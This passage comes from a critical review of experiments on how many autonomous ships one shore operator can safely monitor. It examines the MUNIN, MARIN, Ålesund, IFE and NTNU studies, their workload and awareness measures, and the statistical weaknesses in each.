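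Only the second hypothesis mentions six ships. The others could all be true of an operator with one ship and false of an operator with six, or the reverse if boredom made the operator with one ship less alert. The evidence for the number six therefore depends mainly on the second hypothesis, which the researchers marked as inconclusive.

MacKinnon and colleagues were nevertheless much more positive in their closing remarks. They wrote that they remained "confident" that the workstation had allowed "safe monitoring of six autonomous, unmanned vessels", and that the hypotheses generally confirmed this. The summary at the front of the report concludes only that the main hypothesis "cannot be declined".

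If researchers have not declined a hypothesis, it may be true, or their test may have been too weak to show that it was false. Suppose that an operator misses 5 per cent of red flags with one ship and 10 per cent with six. In a trial with five red flags, the operator would catch them all 77 per cent of the time with one ship and 59 per cent of the time with six. A perfect score is the most likely result in both cases, so it would be almost no evidence of whether six ships had made the operator less safe. To confirm the hypothesis, the researchers would have needed to decide how many misses were acceptable and then run enough incidents to show that the true rate was below that.

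MacKinnon and colleagues did not specify what level of awareness or workload would count as adequate, so it is unclear what result would have led them to reject a hypothesis about the workstation. They did reject one about remote steering, mainly because the operators had not had enough chance to learn how the ship handled and because the equipment had limited functions. They also noted that unfinished software might have affected performance with the workstation, but they remained confident. Both judgments may be reasonable, but MacKinnon and colleagues counted the same kind of problem against only one of the two systems.

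The failed steering test also matters for how many ships one operator can monitor. If steering from the situation room is slow or unreliable, a difficult ship will occupy the operator and captain for longer, and a replacement will have to monitor the operator's other five ships for longer.

The verdict on avoiding another vessel is the hardest to reconcile with what happened at Warnemünde. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close a gap of 4 nautical miles in ten minutes. In that time, the operator has to notice and understand the alarm, call the captain and explain the situation, and the ship has to turn. The 2015 paper by Man and colleagues describes an alarm that came too late and an operator who delayed the call. The February session may have gone better, but there is no way to tell without separate results. Two of the final report's three authors also co-wrote that paper,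 so they knew about the problems.

All three sessions used the same number of ships, so even perfect results could not have shown how much better operators do with three ships than with six. A manager needs that comparison to decide whether extra staff are worth paying for.

The trials tested a concept and weren't designed to find the largest safe number of ships for one operator. MacKinnon and colleagues placed the workstation at level 3 on the nine-step scale that engineers use to rate how close a technology is to everyday use, which roughly means that it had worked in the laboratory. The trials were useful at that stage because they showed that experienced navigators could learn the basic job in a few hours, and they uncovered problems with the alarms and the chain of command that a desk study could have missed.

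In 2022, Kari, Gausdal and Steinert summarised MUNIN's results in *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, before describing their own experiment on workload. They noted that operators were expected to handle up to six ships, and wrote that the results indicated that the project's hypothesis "should be accepted". Their source was the final report by MacKinnon and colleagues, whose strongest verdict was "not declined".

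Part of the confusion may come from the wording of the hypothesis. In the final report, the successful implementation of the workstation's interface and the ability to monitor six ships are a single hypothesis. Kari and colleagues separated them. They wanted to accept the hypothesis that the interface could be implemented successfully, and expected that, if it was, one operator could monitor six ships. They mentioned that the tests of remote steering had not fully succeeded and called for more experiments, but they left out the inconclusive result for two simultaneous events, which was the only verdict that dealt directly with six ships.

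## One, three or six ships: the experiment at MARIN, 2019

MUNIN used six ships throughout, and its test of the hypothesis about that number was inconclusive. In 2019, Arholm compared different numbers of ships at MARIN, in the Dutch town of Wageningen, by having thirteen people watch one, three or six simulated ships. Participants who watched more ships rated their workload higher and their awareness lower. They may also have reacted more slowly, but the groups were too small to tell.

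The experiment was a master's thesis in psychology at Leiden University. Its main aim was to improve the first version of MARIN's workstation for shore operators, and comparing ship counts was one of its other aims. Van der Want and Hasselaar (2019), in *Elements of Smart Shipping*, described MARIN as taking "the first steps" towards a simulated test bed for autonomous ships. Van der Want also co-supervised the thesis.

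### Thirteen people at a new workstation

The participants were all men, aged 21 to 72. Three were maritime students or recent graduates, three were serving mariners and five were former mariners, two of whom knew MARIN's simulator software. The other two participants worked for the traffic service at the port of Rotterdam, which monitors shipping from shore. Arholm wanted this variety because nobody yet knew what kind of person would become a shore operator.

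Within each occupation, participants were randomly assigned to monitor one, three or six ships, to keep the groups comparable. But there were only two traffic controllers, so at least one of the three groups had none. This could matter because controllers' job is to watch many ships at once.

The workstation had five displays, with a layout inspired by MUNIN's. The electronic sea chart, the radar and the conning display would be familiar on any ship's bridge. The fourth display was a window for taking manual control, and the fifth showed the status of the ships. MacKinnon and colleagues had described nine coloured flags for each ship, but technical difficulties at MARIN reduced the status display to a general warning that turned red when a ship had a fault. The participant then had to find out what the fault was.

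The warning made no sound, and no message popped up. Participants in MUNIN had complained about silent alarms, but the warning at MARIN was deliberately silent because Arholm worried that operators who could count on an alarm would stop watching for problems themselves.

Each participant had a half-hour briefing and 20 minutes of practice, whatever the ship count. Someone with six ships therefore had no more time to learn how to switch between them than someone who never had to switch. Four half-hour sessions followed, with medium-sized cargo ships sailing off the Dutch coast and Barcelona. Nothing was planned to go wrong in the first session, which was meant to build trust in the automation. The other three came in random order, each with one incident:

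- A manned vessel approached and broke the COLREGs by passing on the wrong side. Participants could see it from the start, and the danger developed slowly.
- A fishing boat switched on its AIS transmitter and suddenly appeared on the chart, close to one of the autonomous ships.
- A ship's rudder failed and the ship began to leave its course. Its status light turned red, and the participant was supposed to call an "engineer" to fix it.

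The first two incidents required a takeover because the automation gave no warning. The rudder failure was nominally a handover, but a participant who was not looking at the light had to notice the drifting ship unprompted.

### The results

The table gives each group's average, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how much the people in a group differed from one another.

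| | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload (1 to 5, lower is lighter) | 1.80 (0.46) | 2.58 (0.54) | 2.66 (0.26) |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.82 (0.40) | 2.55 (0.45) | 2.61 (0.41) |
| Reaction time, seconds | 36.9 (20.9) | 24.6 (28.9) | 51.6 (33.7) |
| CPA, vessel breaking the COLREGs, nautical miles | 0.50 (0.35) | 0.69 (0.39) | 0.58 (0.29) |
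| CPA, fishing boat, nautical miles | 0.11 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| CPA, rudder failure, nautical miles | 0.29 (0.08) | 0.72 (0.39) | 0.35 (0.16) |

Arholm found that the three groups differed significantly in workload (p = 0.027) and awareness (p = 0.041). If the number of ships had no effect on these ratings, differences at least this large would occur by chance in about three or four of every hundred experiments. In follow-up tests comparing pairs of groups, only the one-ship and six-ship groups differed significantly, in both workload (p = 0.038) and awareness (p = 0.048). The three groups did not differ significantly in reaction time (p = 0.434) or CPA (p = 0.220).

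Even with six ships, the average workload rating was below the middle of the scale. Most participants thought the simulated traffic was too light, so heavier traffic might have raised the ratings.

Participants with three ships had the largest average CPA overall, and the averages for one and six ships were almost the same. Much of the advantage for three ships comes from the rudder failure, where the right response was to call the engineer and reacting sooner made no difference to the distance. The fishing boat was a better test of quick intervention. There the average distance fell from about 200 metres with one ship to about 40 metres with six, as one would expect if more ships made operators less safe. But the four participants with one ship differed so much that one or two of them could account for most of the gap, and the averages are not adjusted for how close the boat was when it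 appeared.

### Why the reaction times settle nothing

On average, participants with six ships took 14.7 seconds longer to react than participants with one, but the experiment does not show whether this difference is real. A real delay of that length would matter, because a ship at 12 knots travels about 90 metres in that time. It would be equally useful to know that there was no delay, because a control centre could then give operators more ships without slowing them down.

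A confidence interval shows why. It gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The calculation needs a typical spread within the groups, which comes from pooling the three standard deviations:

√((20.89² + 28.88² + 33.65²) / 3) ≈ 28.3 seconds

The simple average of the squares is enough here because each group had four reaction times. The six-ship group had five members, but two eye-tracking recordings vanished while Arholm was transferring files, and the loss took one of the five out of this comparison. With twelve people in three groups, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.26, so the difference between six ships and one is

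14.7 ± 2.26 × 28.3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 14.7 ± 45.3 seconds

or roughly −31 to +60 seconds. At one end, operators with six ships react half a minute sooner than operators with one. At the other, they react a full minute later, by which time a ship at 12 knots has gone another 370 metres. That is more than the average distance by which any group cleared the fishing boat. The interval is approximate, since it assumes that reaction times follow a bell curve, and in reality a few very slow responses usually stretch them out.

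The p-value of 0.434 does not show that the ship count made no difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns that in a small study even large effects may be "drowned in noise". Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, and concluding that there is no meaningful effect only if the data exclude anything larger. Suppose a control centre could tolerate a delay of 20 seconds. Even if the one-ship and six-ship groups at MARIN had reacted equally fast on average, the confidence interval for the difference would have run from −45 to +45 seconds. Participants differed so much that the six-ship group would have had to react over 25 seconds faster than the one-ship group to show that six ships were safe by that standard. A better trial would need many more participants.

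Some of the spread comes from averaging very different incidents. Participants took an average of 16 seconds to respond to the vessel breaking the COLREGs, 65 seconds to the fishing boat and 55 seconds to the rudder failure. The standard deviation for the rudder failure was 76 seconds, larger than the average.

The data also seem to have gaps. Response times average about 45 seconds across the three incidents but about 38 across the three groups, and these figures would agree if every participant had a time for every incident. A participant with no recorded time for the fishing boat would look faster than one who responded to it late. The gaps also weaken the finding that participants who reacted sooner kept further from the fishing boat. The correlation was strong (−0.82), but its p-value of 0.025 fits a sample of eight participants, not thirteen.

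The three-ship group had the fastest reactions and the largest distances, but this pattern could easily be chance. The same calculation puts reactions with three ships anywhere from 58 seconds faster to 33 seconds slower than with one. The results therefore don't establish that one ship is dull, six are too many and three are about right.

### From one ship to three, and from three to six

The ratings, by contrast, changed mostly between one ship and three. Average workload rose by 0.78 points between one and three ships, but by only 0.08 between three and six. Self-rated awareness worsened by 0.73 points over the first interval and by 0.06 over the second.

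If this pattern is real, most of the added effort comes from having to divide one's attention at all. With a single ship, the operator always has the right chart and radar picture open and never has to remember the situation elsewhere. With a second ship, the operator has to switch between pictures and remember what was happening on the other ship. A sixth ship only adds one more to those the operator is already checking in turn, at least while nothing goes wrong on it. This would appeal to a shipping company, because an operator already monitoring three ships could take on another three with almost no extra effort.

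The data are too thin to support that. The 95 per cent intervals for the change in workload, calculated from the published averages, are about 0.1 to 1.4 points from one ship to three and about −0.6 to 0.7 points from three to six. The increase from three ships to six could therefore be nearly as large as the estimated increase from one to three. The six-ship group also faced the same number of staged incidents as the others, although a larger fleet would normally produce more.

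Arholm concluded that awareness fell and workload rose once a participant had more than one ship. This goes slightly further than the follow-up tests, which found no significant difference between one ship and three. But the conclusion isn't unreasonable. Compared on their own, the one-ship and three-ship groups give a p-value of about 0.03 for both ratings, and the difference loses significance only after correcting for the three pairwise comparisons. The difference between one ship and three was also almost as large as the difference between one and six, but the comparison included one fewer participant.

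Ratings are also hard to compare between groups because each participant worked with only one ship count. Someone who gave six ships a 3 for mental demand had never tried the job with one ship for comparison. People may judge a task against what they expected, and participants given six ships presumably expected to be busy. That would make the three groups' ratings more alike than their actual effort.

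### Feeling aware

The awareness ratings may not be a separate result from the workload ratings. Participants' scores on the two correlated at 0.94, so either score predicts nearly 90 per cent of the variation in the other. Arholm took this as a sign that the questions worked, since in theory awareness suffers when workload rises. But the scores could also correlate this closely because both sets of questions measured how hard the session had felt.

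Other research makes the second explanation more likely. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which surveyed fourteen systematic reviews, found that in most studies SART ratings did not correlate significantly with tests that ask factual questions about the situation. One explanation it reports is that the ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their own awareness. In a flight-simulator experiment, *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, inexperienced pilots had lower SART scores when they were given a second task. Most of the drop came from higher demands on their attention, while the change in their understanding of the situation was small and not statistically significant. The MARIN questions had no item on understanding, so they could detect only the change in demands on attention.

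When researchers measure awareness and workload separately, the two are not always correlated. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased, but 30 per cent of the participants showed no correlation between the two on either workload measure. Some operators apparently keep track of a situation while working very hard, and they would get a poor score on a questionnaire that counts effort as a lack of awareness.

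Three of the four MARIN questions also asked about "the incident", but the first session had none, so it is unclear what participants were rating for that session when they described how much time they had to solve it. This makes it harder to interpret another finding in the thesis, that participants felt more aware in the quiet session than in the sessions with the fishing boat and the rudder failure.

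The review also suggests why the awareness ratings correlated more strongly with participants' sense of success (0.61) than with their CPA. People rate their awareness after the event, and those who believe things went well may assume they knew what was going on. An operator whose ship passed safely because the other vessel turned away could rate both their success and their awareness highly.

### Ships aground

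Unplanned accidents provide some of the most useful evidence in the thesis. Every participant with more than one ship concentrated too much on one of them at some point. Arholm linked this to many groundings and collisions, especially in the fishing-boat session, when most participants hit something or ran aground. The thesis does not give the number of accidents for each group, which might have been a better measure of safety than CPA.

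Two ships ran aground in the quiet first session, both in the six-ship group. In each case, the participant had taken manual control of the ship to slow it down, left it to check on the others, and returned to find it aground. The workstation could not change a ship's speed while keeping it on its automatic route. An operator with one ship can keep steering it manually, but an operator with six must either neglect the other five or leave one with nobody steering. Both accidents came early, after 20 minutes of practice, so a better-trained operator might have avoided them.

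Other accidents happened because participants mixed up the ships, which Arholm called "ship confusion". When a participant selected a ship on the status display, the radar and conning display switched to it but the control window did not. Some participants then took control of the wrong ship, and at least one ship ran aground as a result. Porathe had warned of such mix-ups before MUNIN's trials, and they did happen in the MARIN experiment, although the workstation made the mistake unusually easy. Seven participants mentioned the problem, nearly all of whom were monitoring more than one ship.

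The surviving eye-tracking recordings help to explain the late reactions to the rudder failure. Arholm had planned to use eye movements as an objective measure of awareness but had to use reaction time instead, partly because the software could not export the path of a participant's gaze. The recordings also varied too much in length for statistical tests. They show that participants directed about 70 per cent of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) at the sea chart. Participants looked least at the status display, even in the session where its red light was the warning. The display was in the bottom corner of the left-hand monitor, and most participants discovered the fault from the chart or the radar instead.

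### The interface or the number of ships

The thesis concludes that the workstation "fails to support" awareness for more than one ship. Arholm considered whether the cause might be that nobody can properly monitor more than one, but gave more weight to the workstation's design and recommended building future systems for several ships.

Many of the problems look fixable. A designer can make all the displays switch together, move the warning light and show clearly which ships are under manual control. Participants needed eight clicks to find out how close another vessel would pass. One man with a single ship avoided this by covering much of his chart with windows showing the figures, which would hardly have been possible with six. In such cases, a poor interface hinders an operator more with each additional ship, and a better one would presumably reduce the difference between monitoring one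 ship and monitoring six.

It is less clear that a better design would stop operators from becoming absorbed in one ship. One participant with six ships suggested a reminder when a ship had gone unwatched for too long, which might help, but an operator in the middle of avoiding a collision would have to ignore it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to test an old and a new interface with both one ship and six, and see whether the difference between one ship and six is smaller with the new interface. The MARIN experiment used only one interface. Participants gave it an average usability score of 68.65 out of 100, close to the industry average of 68, and the scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

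The workstation did not clearly succeed with one ship either. Participants who monitored only one still took 37 seconds on average to react. Some of them tapped their fingers, whistled or took phone calls, which those with more ships did not do. Four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour, and another said he could not do it for a full working day. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so the experiment could not show whether boredom would eventually make one ship as risky to monitor as several. Most participants never fully trusted the automation, so they may also have watched it more closely than operators who were used to it would.

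At the end, Arholm asked the participants how many ships one operator could safely handle. The answers ranged from two to more than ten, and the most common was four, which only three people gave. Participants who had watched one ship mostly suggested two to four, and those who had watched three suggested three or four. Those who had watched six generally chose a number below six.

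## Workload in two Norwegian studies, 2022 and 2023

Two Norwegian studies followed the MARIN experiment, and operators in both reported a heavier workload with more ships. Kari and colleagues could not show that the additional ships caused this, because they also made the weather, traffic and several other conditions worse, and they had only three participants. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) compared supervising one ship with supervising three.

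### Three operators in Ålesund

Kari and colleagues used the navigation simulators of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Ålesund. The instructor's room served as the shore control centre, and ship-bridge simulators represented the ships. The participants were three men who worked in the maritime sector but were not expert simulator users. They monitored each ship's speed, heading, engine, rudder and propeller, and could send the ship high-level commands. If a red alarm appeared, they had to call the ship by radio.

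Each man went through three sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, the longest the brain-recording equipment allowed. In the first, he sat in a quiet room and read a book or newspaper for a baseline. He then did an easy scenario, followed by a hard one. The "nine experiments" in the paper are these three sessions for each of three people.

| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ships to monitor | 3 | 5 |
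| Other traffic | 5 or more vessels | 15 or more vessels |
| Waters | Kristiansund to Trondheim, low difficulty | Vatlestraumen, moderate difficulty |
| Visibility | Good, daylight | Bad, night |
| Weather | Moderate wind, calm sea | Strong wind, choppy sea |
| Radio calls | No | Yes |
| Risk of accident | None | Two |

The workload scores rose from 3.2 to 18.5 for the first participant, from 7.5 to 11.86 for the second and from 5.2 to 16.6 for the third. The second scenario was almost certainly harder, but it differed from the first in seven ways, and their effects can't be separated. The number of ships rose by two thirds while the traffic roughly tripled, so the additional ships may not have been the main cause.

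Kari and colleagues described each scenario as a "package" of factors. This suited their main question, whether stress rises with workload, because they needed one scenario to be clearly harder than the other. To isolate the effect of the number of ships, they would have needed a third scenario with five ships in daylight, calm water and light traffic, and they would have had to vary the order of the scenarios. The hard scenario always came last, so fatigue could have raised its scores or practice lowered them.

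### The scores and the tests

The study used the full version of NASA-TLX, which has a second step after the ratings. The participant sees 15 cards, each with two of the six scales on it, and circles the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times he circles a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is

(sum of rating × weight) / 15

The weights add up to 15, so the score is an average of the ratings and cannot exceed the highest one. According to the paper, the ratings ran from 1 to 7, yet four of the six published scores are above 7. The participants may have used the common paper form instead, which divides each scale into 20 steps. A score of 18.5 would then be close to the maximum, but it would mean a very light load on a scale up to 100, which is also commonly used to report NASA-TLX. The scores therefore show that workload went up, but not whether monitoring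 five ships brought any participant near a limit.

The paper's published workload scores rose by 10.4 points on average, but its statistical test used numbers that rose by an average of 2.66. Rises of 2, 3 and 3 points would reproduce the paper's test result exactly, so the researchers probably tested the answers to a single question on the seven-point scale. The same test on the published scores gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, because the three men's scores rose by such different amounts.

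There are also misprints. The test produces a value *t*, the average change divided by its uncertainty. With three participants there are two degrees of freedom, and the p-value follows from a short formula:

p = 1 − *t* / √(*t*² + 2)

For overall workload, *t* is −8.00 (the minus sign only gives the direction), so p is about 0.015. The paper gives 0.15, but this is surely a misplaced decimal point, because the result is described as significant and the confidence interval excludes zero. Participants also seem to have rated separately how much stress several of the factors caused. The table gives the average rises from the easy scenario to the hard one, with recalculated p-values.

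| Rating | Average rise | *t* | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 2.66 | 8.00 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Stress, number of ships | 4.00 | 6.92 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Stress, weather | 3.66 | 11.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Stress, radio calls | 2.66 | 3.02 | 0.94 | 0.094 |
| Stress, risk of accident | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

(The paper's own table has 0.11 as the *t* for weather, but its text has 11.00, which matches the p-value.)

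The corrected p-values do not change which results were significant. The stress rating for radio calls rose by as much as overall workload did, and missed significance only because the three men's ratings varied more. The uncorrected p-value of 0.94 would instead suggest that radio calls made no difference at all. Kari and colleagues concluded that radio calls and accident risk did not significantly affect stress, but with three participants, that is weak evidence that they had no effect.

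The rating for the number of ships rose most, by 4 points out of a possible 6. This is the study's most direct evidence on ship count, but it depends on the participants knowing what had caused their stress. A participant with five ships in heavy traffic at night could easily blame the ships for stress that came mostly from the traffic, or from not being able to see it.

### What the brain signals can show

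EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. Unlike a questionnaire filled in afterwards, EEG records continuously, so it might show the minute in which a shore operator with five ships began to struggle.

The participants in Ålesund each wore a cap with 32 electrodes. Kari and colleagues measured five frequency bands at each electrode and calculated how strongly each of the resulting 160 measures correlated with the conditions in the scenarios. The strongest correlations were in the beta and gamma bands, the two highest-frequency bands. The researchers concluded that beta and gamma power increased with the number of ships.

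The correlations can't support that because of the same confound. The easy scenario had three ships and a calm sea throughout, while the hard one had five ships and a choppy sea. Any signal that correlates with the number of ships across the two scenarios therefore correlates equally well with the waves, and the paper shows a single map of electrodes for both. The same data would also support a claim that beta and gamma power increase after dark, since the hard scenario took place at night.

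The three men's brain signals also had little in common. The first participant had only weak correlations, below 0.3. The second had strong ones (0.5 or more) at two electrodes, and the third had one at a different electrode. No electrode showed a moderate or strong correlation in more than one participant. The first participant reported the largest rise in workload despite having the weakest correlations, and the second reported the smallest. Across these three people, the brain signals and the ratings hardly match, although Kari and colleagues thought they supported each other. People use rating scales differently, so this mismatch doesn't show that EEG fails to measure workload.

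The data set's 42,084 samples came from only three participants, and samples taken moments apart are nearly identical. If an electrode dried out or shifted between the two scenarios, the change would appear in thousands of samples and look like a robust effect. Jaw and neck muscles also produce signals in the beta and gamma range, and only the hard scenario had radio calls, so muscle activity from speaking may have differed between the scenarios. The paper describes filters for sharp spikes and slow drift but none for muscle activity.

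The correlations show that something in the recordings changed between sessions, but not what caused the change or which electrode to monitor on a fourth operator. The change is a reason to run a larger study.

Martin Steinert, one of the paper's co-authors, later worked on a larger test of such measures. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play Tetris while switching off occasional alarms. This task stood in for control-room work and required no maritime training. Everyone played an easy game, a hard game and one that became steadily harder, in an order that varied between participants. The EEG recordings were usable for 25 of them.

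Beta power at two of the eight electrodes was higher in the first minute of the hard game than in the first minute of the easy one. Dybvik and colleagues could not say whether this meant a higher load or mental fatigue, because earlier studies had found that beta power could rise or fall with either. In the game that became harder, no EEG measure distinguished one minute from another. This is discouraging for using EEG to set a ship count, because the practical question is usually about a small increase, such as whether an operator with three ships can take a fourth.

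The Tetris players also rated the hard game as more work than the easy one (4.53 against 3.40 on a seven-point scale), yet they switched off the alarms about equally fast in both. Flipping a switch is much simpler than saving a ship, so shore operators might not respond as quickly under a higher workload. Still, the result means that a higher workload score cannot replace a measurement of performance. Kari and colleagues did not report reaction times or how the participants handled the two accident risks.

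### Gamers, navigators and display designs

Kaarstad and colleagues were from the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), a Norwegian research institute, and Kongsberg Maritime, which makes ship control systems. They ran two simulator exercises, with gamers as novices and navigators as experts. According to their abstract, workload was higher with three ships than with one.

That agrees with MARIN's results, where most of the rise in workload came between one ship and three. The abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so a control centre cannot judge from it alone how much effort the second and third ships add for an operator. It is also unclear from the abstract whether traffic and staged events stayed the same when the number of ships changed. If they did not, the comparison has the same problem as the one in Ålesund.

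The exercises also compared several display designs. The choice of design affected how well the navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly difficult for the gamers. A centre that hires people without sea experience may therefore need different screens from one that hires navigators, or may have to start its operators with fewer ships.

Arholm had left open whether the interface or the number of ships was to blame. The comparison of designs by Kaarstad and colleagues only partly helps answer this, because they asked how navigators experienced the designs while supervising three ships. It can show which of the designs is best for three ships, but not whether a better design narrows the gap between one ship and three.

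### Where eight navigators looked

In a companion paper, *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (2023), the same team, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, looked more closely at what operators do with three ships. They fitted eight trained navigators with eye-tracking glasses. Four worked for a ferry company and four had become vessel traffic operators. The navigators had an average of 22 years of maritime experience and knew the area, the Oslofjord crossing between Moss and Horten.

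The participants supervised three unmanned cargo ships for about twelve minutes in hazy weather. Two screens showed charts, one zoomed out and one more detailed, and a third showed video from each ship's bridge. The scenario was a recording, so all participants saw the same events and could not intervene. They said aloud what they would have done, and could make radio calls that an instructor answered.

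Gaze data from six of the eight participants were usable. Five spent 60 to 90 per cent of their time looking at the charts, while the sixth looked slightly more at the video. The preference for charts makes sense with several ships, because a chart can show all three and the traffic around them at once, while each camera shows only what lies ahead of one ship.

The pattern changed when a leisure boat and one of the ships, ASKO 2, came onto a collision course. Only four recordings were good enough for this part of the analysis. All four participants were looking at the conflict within about 27 to 42 seconds, and about half a minute later they were mainly watching the video. They said afterwards that they had wanted to confirm what they saw on the chart. But according to the scenario description, the boat was not visible in the ship's camera view, so the participants seem to have spent some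 of the most critical time searching for it there.

Høstmark and colleagues suggested that the shift to video might be a sign of attention tunnelling, a narrowing of attention that had also troubled operators in the MUNIN trials. Five of the six participants also kept their gaze close to ASKO 2 and the boat during the conflict. Focusing on the ship in danger is sensible unless another ship needs help.

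In this scenario, the boat turned away after nearly two and a half minutes, and 57 seconds later another ship, ASKO 1, hit a dock at 10 knots because it had failed to slow down. If ASKO 1 held that speed for those 57 seconds, it was about 290 metres from the dock when the boat turned away. The paper does not report how many participants noticed the failure in time, which would have been strong evidence about supervising three ships.

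The recorded scenario probably also made the job easier than in practice. A real operator who took control of ASKO 2 would have had to steer it, leaving less time for the other two ships. All eight participants monitored three ships, so the results cannot show whether they would have noticed the boat sooner if they had monitored only one. They completed NASA-TLX after the scenario, but the paper does not report the scores.

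### One data set or two

Those scores may well be part of the evidence in Kaarstad and colleagues' workload paper. The two papers have the same four authors, appeared at the same conference and describe navigators supervising three ships. The eye-tracking results are therefore best read as more detail on one of that team's exercises, not as independent confirmation of the effect of ship count from a third study.

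A similar question arises about the 2024 experiment by Veitch and colleagues at NTNU, which also compared gamers with navigators and one vessel with three. Høstmark and colleagues worked in a project named Land-based Operation of Autonomous Ships, in which NTNU was a partner. IFE's *Onshore supervision of autonomous ships* apparently describes the same project, with Kongsberg Maritime as its owner and IFE and NTNU as research partners.

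The eye-tracking sessions were clearly separate from the NTNU experiment, since they used a recorded scenario at Kongsberg Norcontrol, whereas the NTNU participants took control of a vessel twice. It is less clear whether any of the gamers or navigators in Kaarstad and colleagues' other exercise also took part at NTNU. The two papers have no authors in common and no mention of shared participants or sessions in their abstracts, which suggests but does not prove that the experiments were separate. Even if they were, partners in one project may have shared ideas about scenarios and displays, so agreement between the two papers is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies.

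Four publications cover the same NTNU experiment with 32 people: the 2024 article, a preprint, the analysis of human errors by Cheng and colleagues, and Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels*, which includes the experiment as its fourth paper.

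## One ship against three: the NTNU experiment, 2024

Kaarstad and colleagues had compared one ship with three by asking operators about their workload. In an experiment published in 2024, Veitch and colleagues measured what operators did when a boat was about to hit one of their ferries. Operators performed worse with three ferries than with one. They also performed worse when they had only 20 seconds to act or had no decision support. In a further analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that late reactions were concentrated among participants who had 20 seconds. With 60 seconds, everyone took control in time, even with three ferries.

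### The ferries and the control room

The simulated ferries were copies of milliAmpere2, an autonomous passenger ferry that NTNU developed between 2019 and 2021 to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The real ferry operated there for three weeks in 2022. The virtual ferry has the same shape and inertia as the real one. It travels at 3 knots and crosses the canal in just over a minute, not counting docking. The other boats in the simulation sail along the canal at about 5 knots.

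Participants worked in NTNU's Shore Control Lab, which has a control room for monitoring a fleet, a section from which researchers instruct and record the operators, and an observation room for visitors (Alsos, Veitch and colleagues, 2022, *NTNU Shore Control Lab*). The lab's simulator, Autoferry Gemini, lets researchers stage dangerous situations without endangering passengers. According to NTNU's *Does an autonomous ferry need a captain*, the team built on Gemini with Unity, a video-game engine, to prototype control centres. In a master's thesis on a ferry simulator of this kind, Hanssen (2022) found that game design helped participants immerse themselves in the operator's role, but warned that too much focus on the game could make the simulator less accurate.

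The operator had three views. A map of the whole canal showed the supervised ferries in green and all other boats in pink. Close-ups showed the surroundings, heading and ports of every ferry at once. The main view showed one ferry at a time, with its speed and messages from the automation, such as a notice that a boat had come within detection range. A button switched the ferry to manual control, and a joystick set its course and speed.

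An operator with one ferry could stay in the main view. An operator with three had to switch between them, work out from the close-ups which ferry was in danger, and follow heavier traffic on the map. But one map covered all three ferries because they were in the same canal. MUNIN's six bulk carriers would have been in different stretches of ocean, each with its own traffic and weather. In that respect, two extra ferries probably add less to the job than two extra cargo ships would.

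The lab was still developing its interface in these years. In *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022) examined a first prototype in a workshop, going through an imagined handover and looking for what could go wrong at each step. They found that the centre lacked procedures, an emergency plan and an "alarm philosophy" (principles for what should trigger an alarm and how). They also wanted better explanations from the automation. The 2024 results may therefore depend partly on an immature interface, as the results at MARIN did.

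### Thirty-two people and thirty-two combinations

Veitch and colleagues varied five factors, each with two settings.

| Factor | Settings | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Gamer or navigator | The navigators held Norwegian certificates and worked on coastal ferries; the gamers regularly played video games |
| Monitoring time | 5 or 30 minutes | How long the participant watched before the collision threat |
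| Number of vessels | One or three | Fewer than ten other boats with one ferry, fifteen with three |
| Available time | 20 or 60 seconds | From the start of the threat to the collision |
| Decision support | Present or absent | In the collision task, whether a warning asked the operator to take control |

The participants were 27 men and 5 women aged 18 to 65, half gamers and half navigators. Eleven of the sixteen navigators held the highest class of certificate, which has no limit on ship size. The researchers chose the two monitoring times because earlier work suggested that people stay vigilant for 5 minutes but probably no longer are after 20 to 30 minutes.

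*Dataset for* (Veitch, 2023), the record of the raw data, describes 32 trials with one participant each, so each of the 32 possible combinations probably had exactly one person. Cheng and colleagues published figures consistent with this. They divided the participants into eight groups by number of vessels, available time and warning, and in each group the share who reacted in time was a multiple of a quarter, as it would be with four people per group. However, testing only sixteen of the combinations, with two people each, could also have produced groups of four.

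In either case, each factor splits the participants into two groups of 16. In a fully balanced design, the 16 people with three ferries include eight gamers and eight navigators, and eight of the 16 have 20 seconds to act. The 16 with one ferry are divided the same way, so differences in skill or time pressure should not distort the comparison. Five separate experiments with groups of the same size would have needed 160 people rather than 32.

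The comparison is still fairly rough. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of σ, the uncertainty (standard error) of the difference between two groups of 16 is

σ × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35σ

An effect has to be about as large as σ to have an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual significance threshold. A smaller effect of ship count could easily matter for safety and still go undetected.

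Combined effects are harder to measure. To find out whether extra ferries do more harm when time is short, researchers have to compare two differences, each between groups of eight. The standard error is then

σ × √(4/8) ≈ 0.71σ

which is twice as large. There are also ten possible pairs of factors. If no pair had any combined effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40 per cent of the time.

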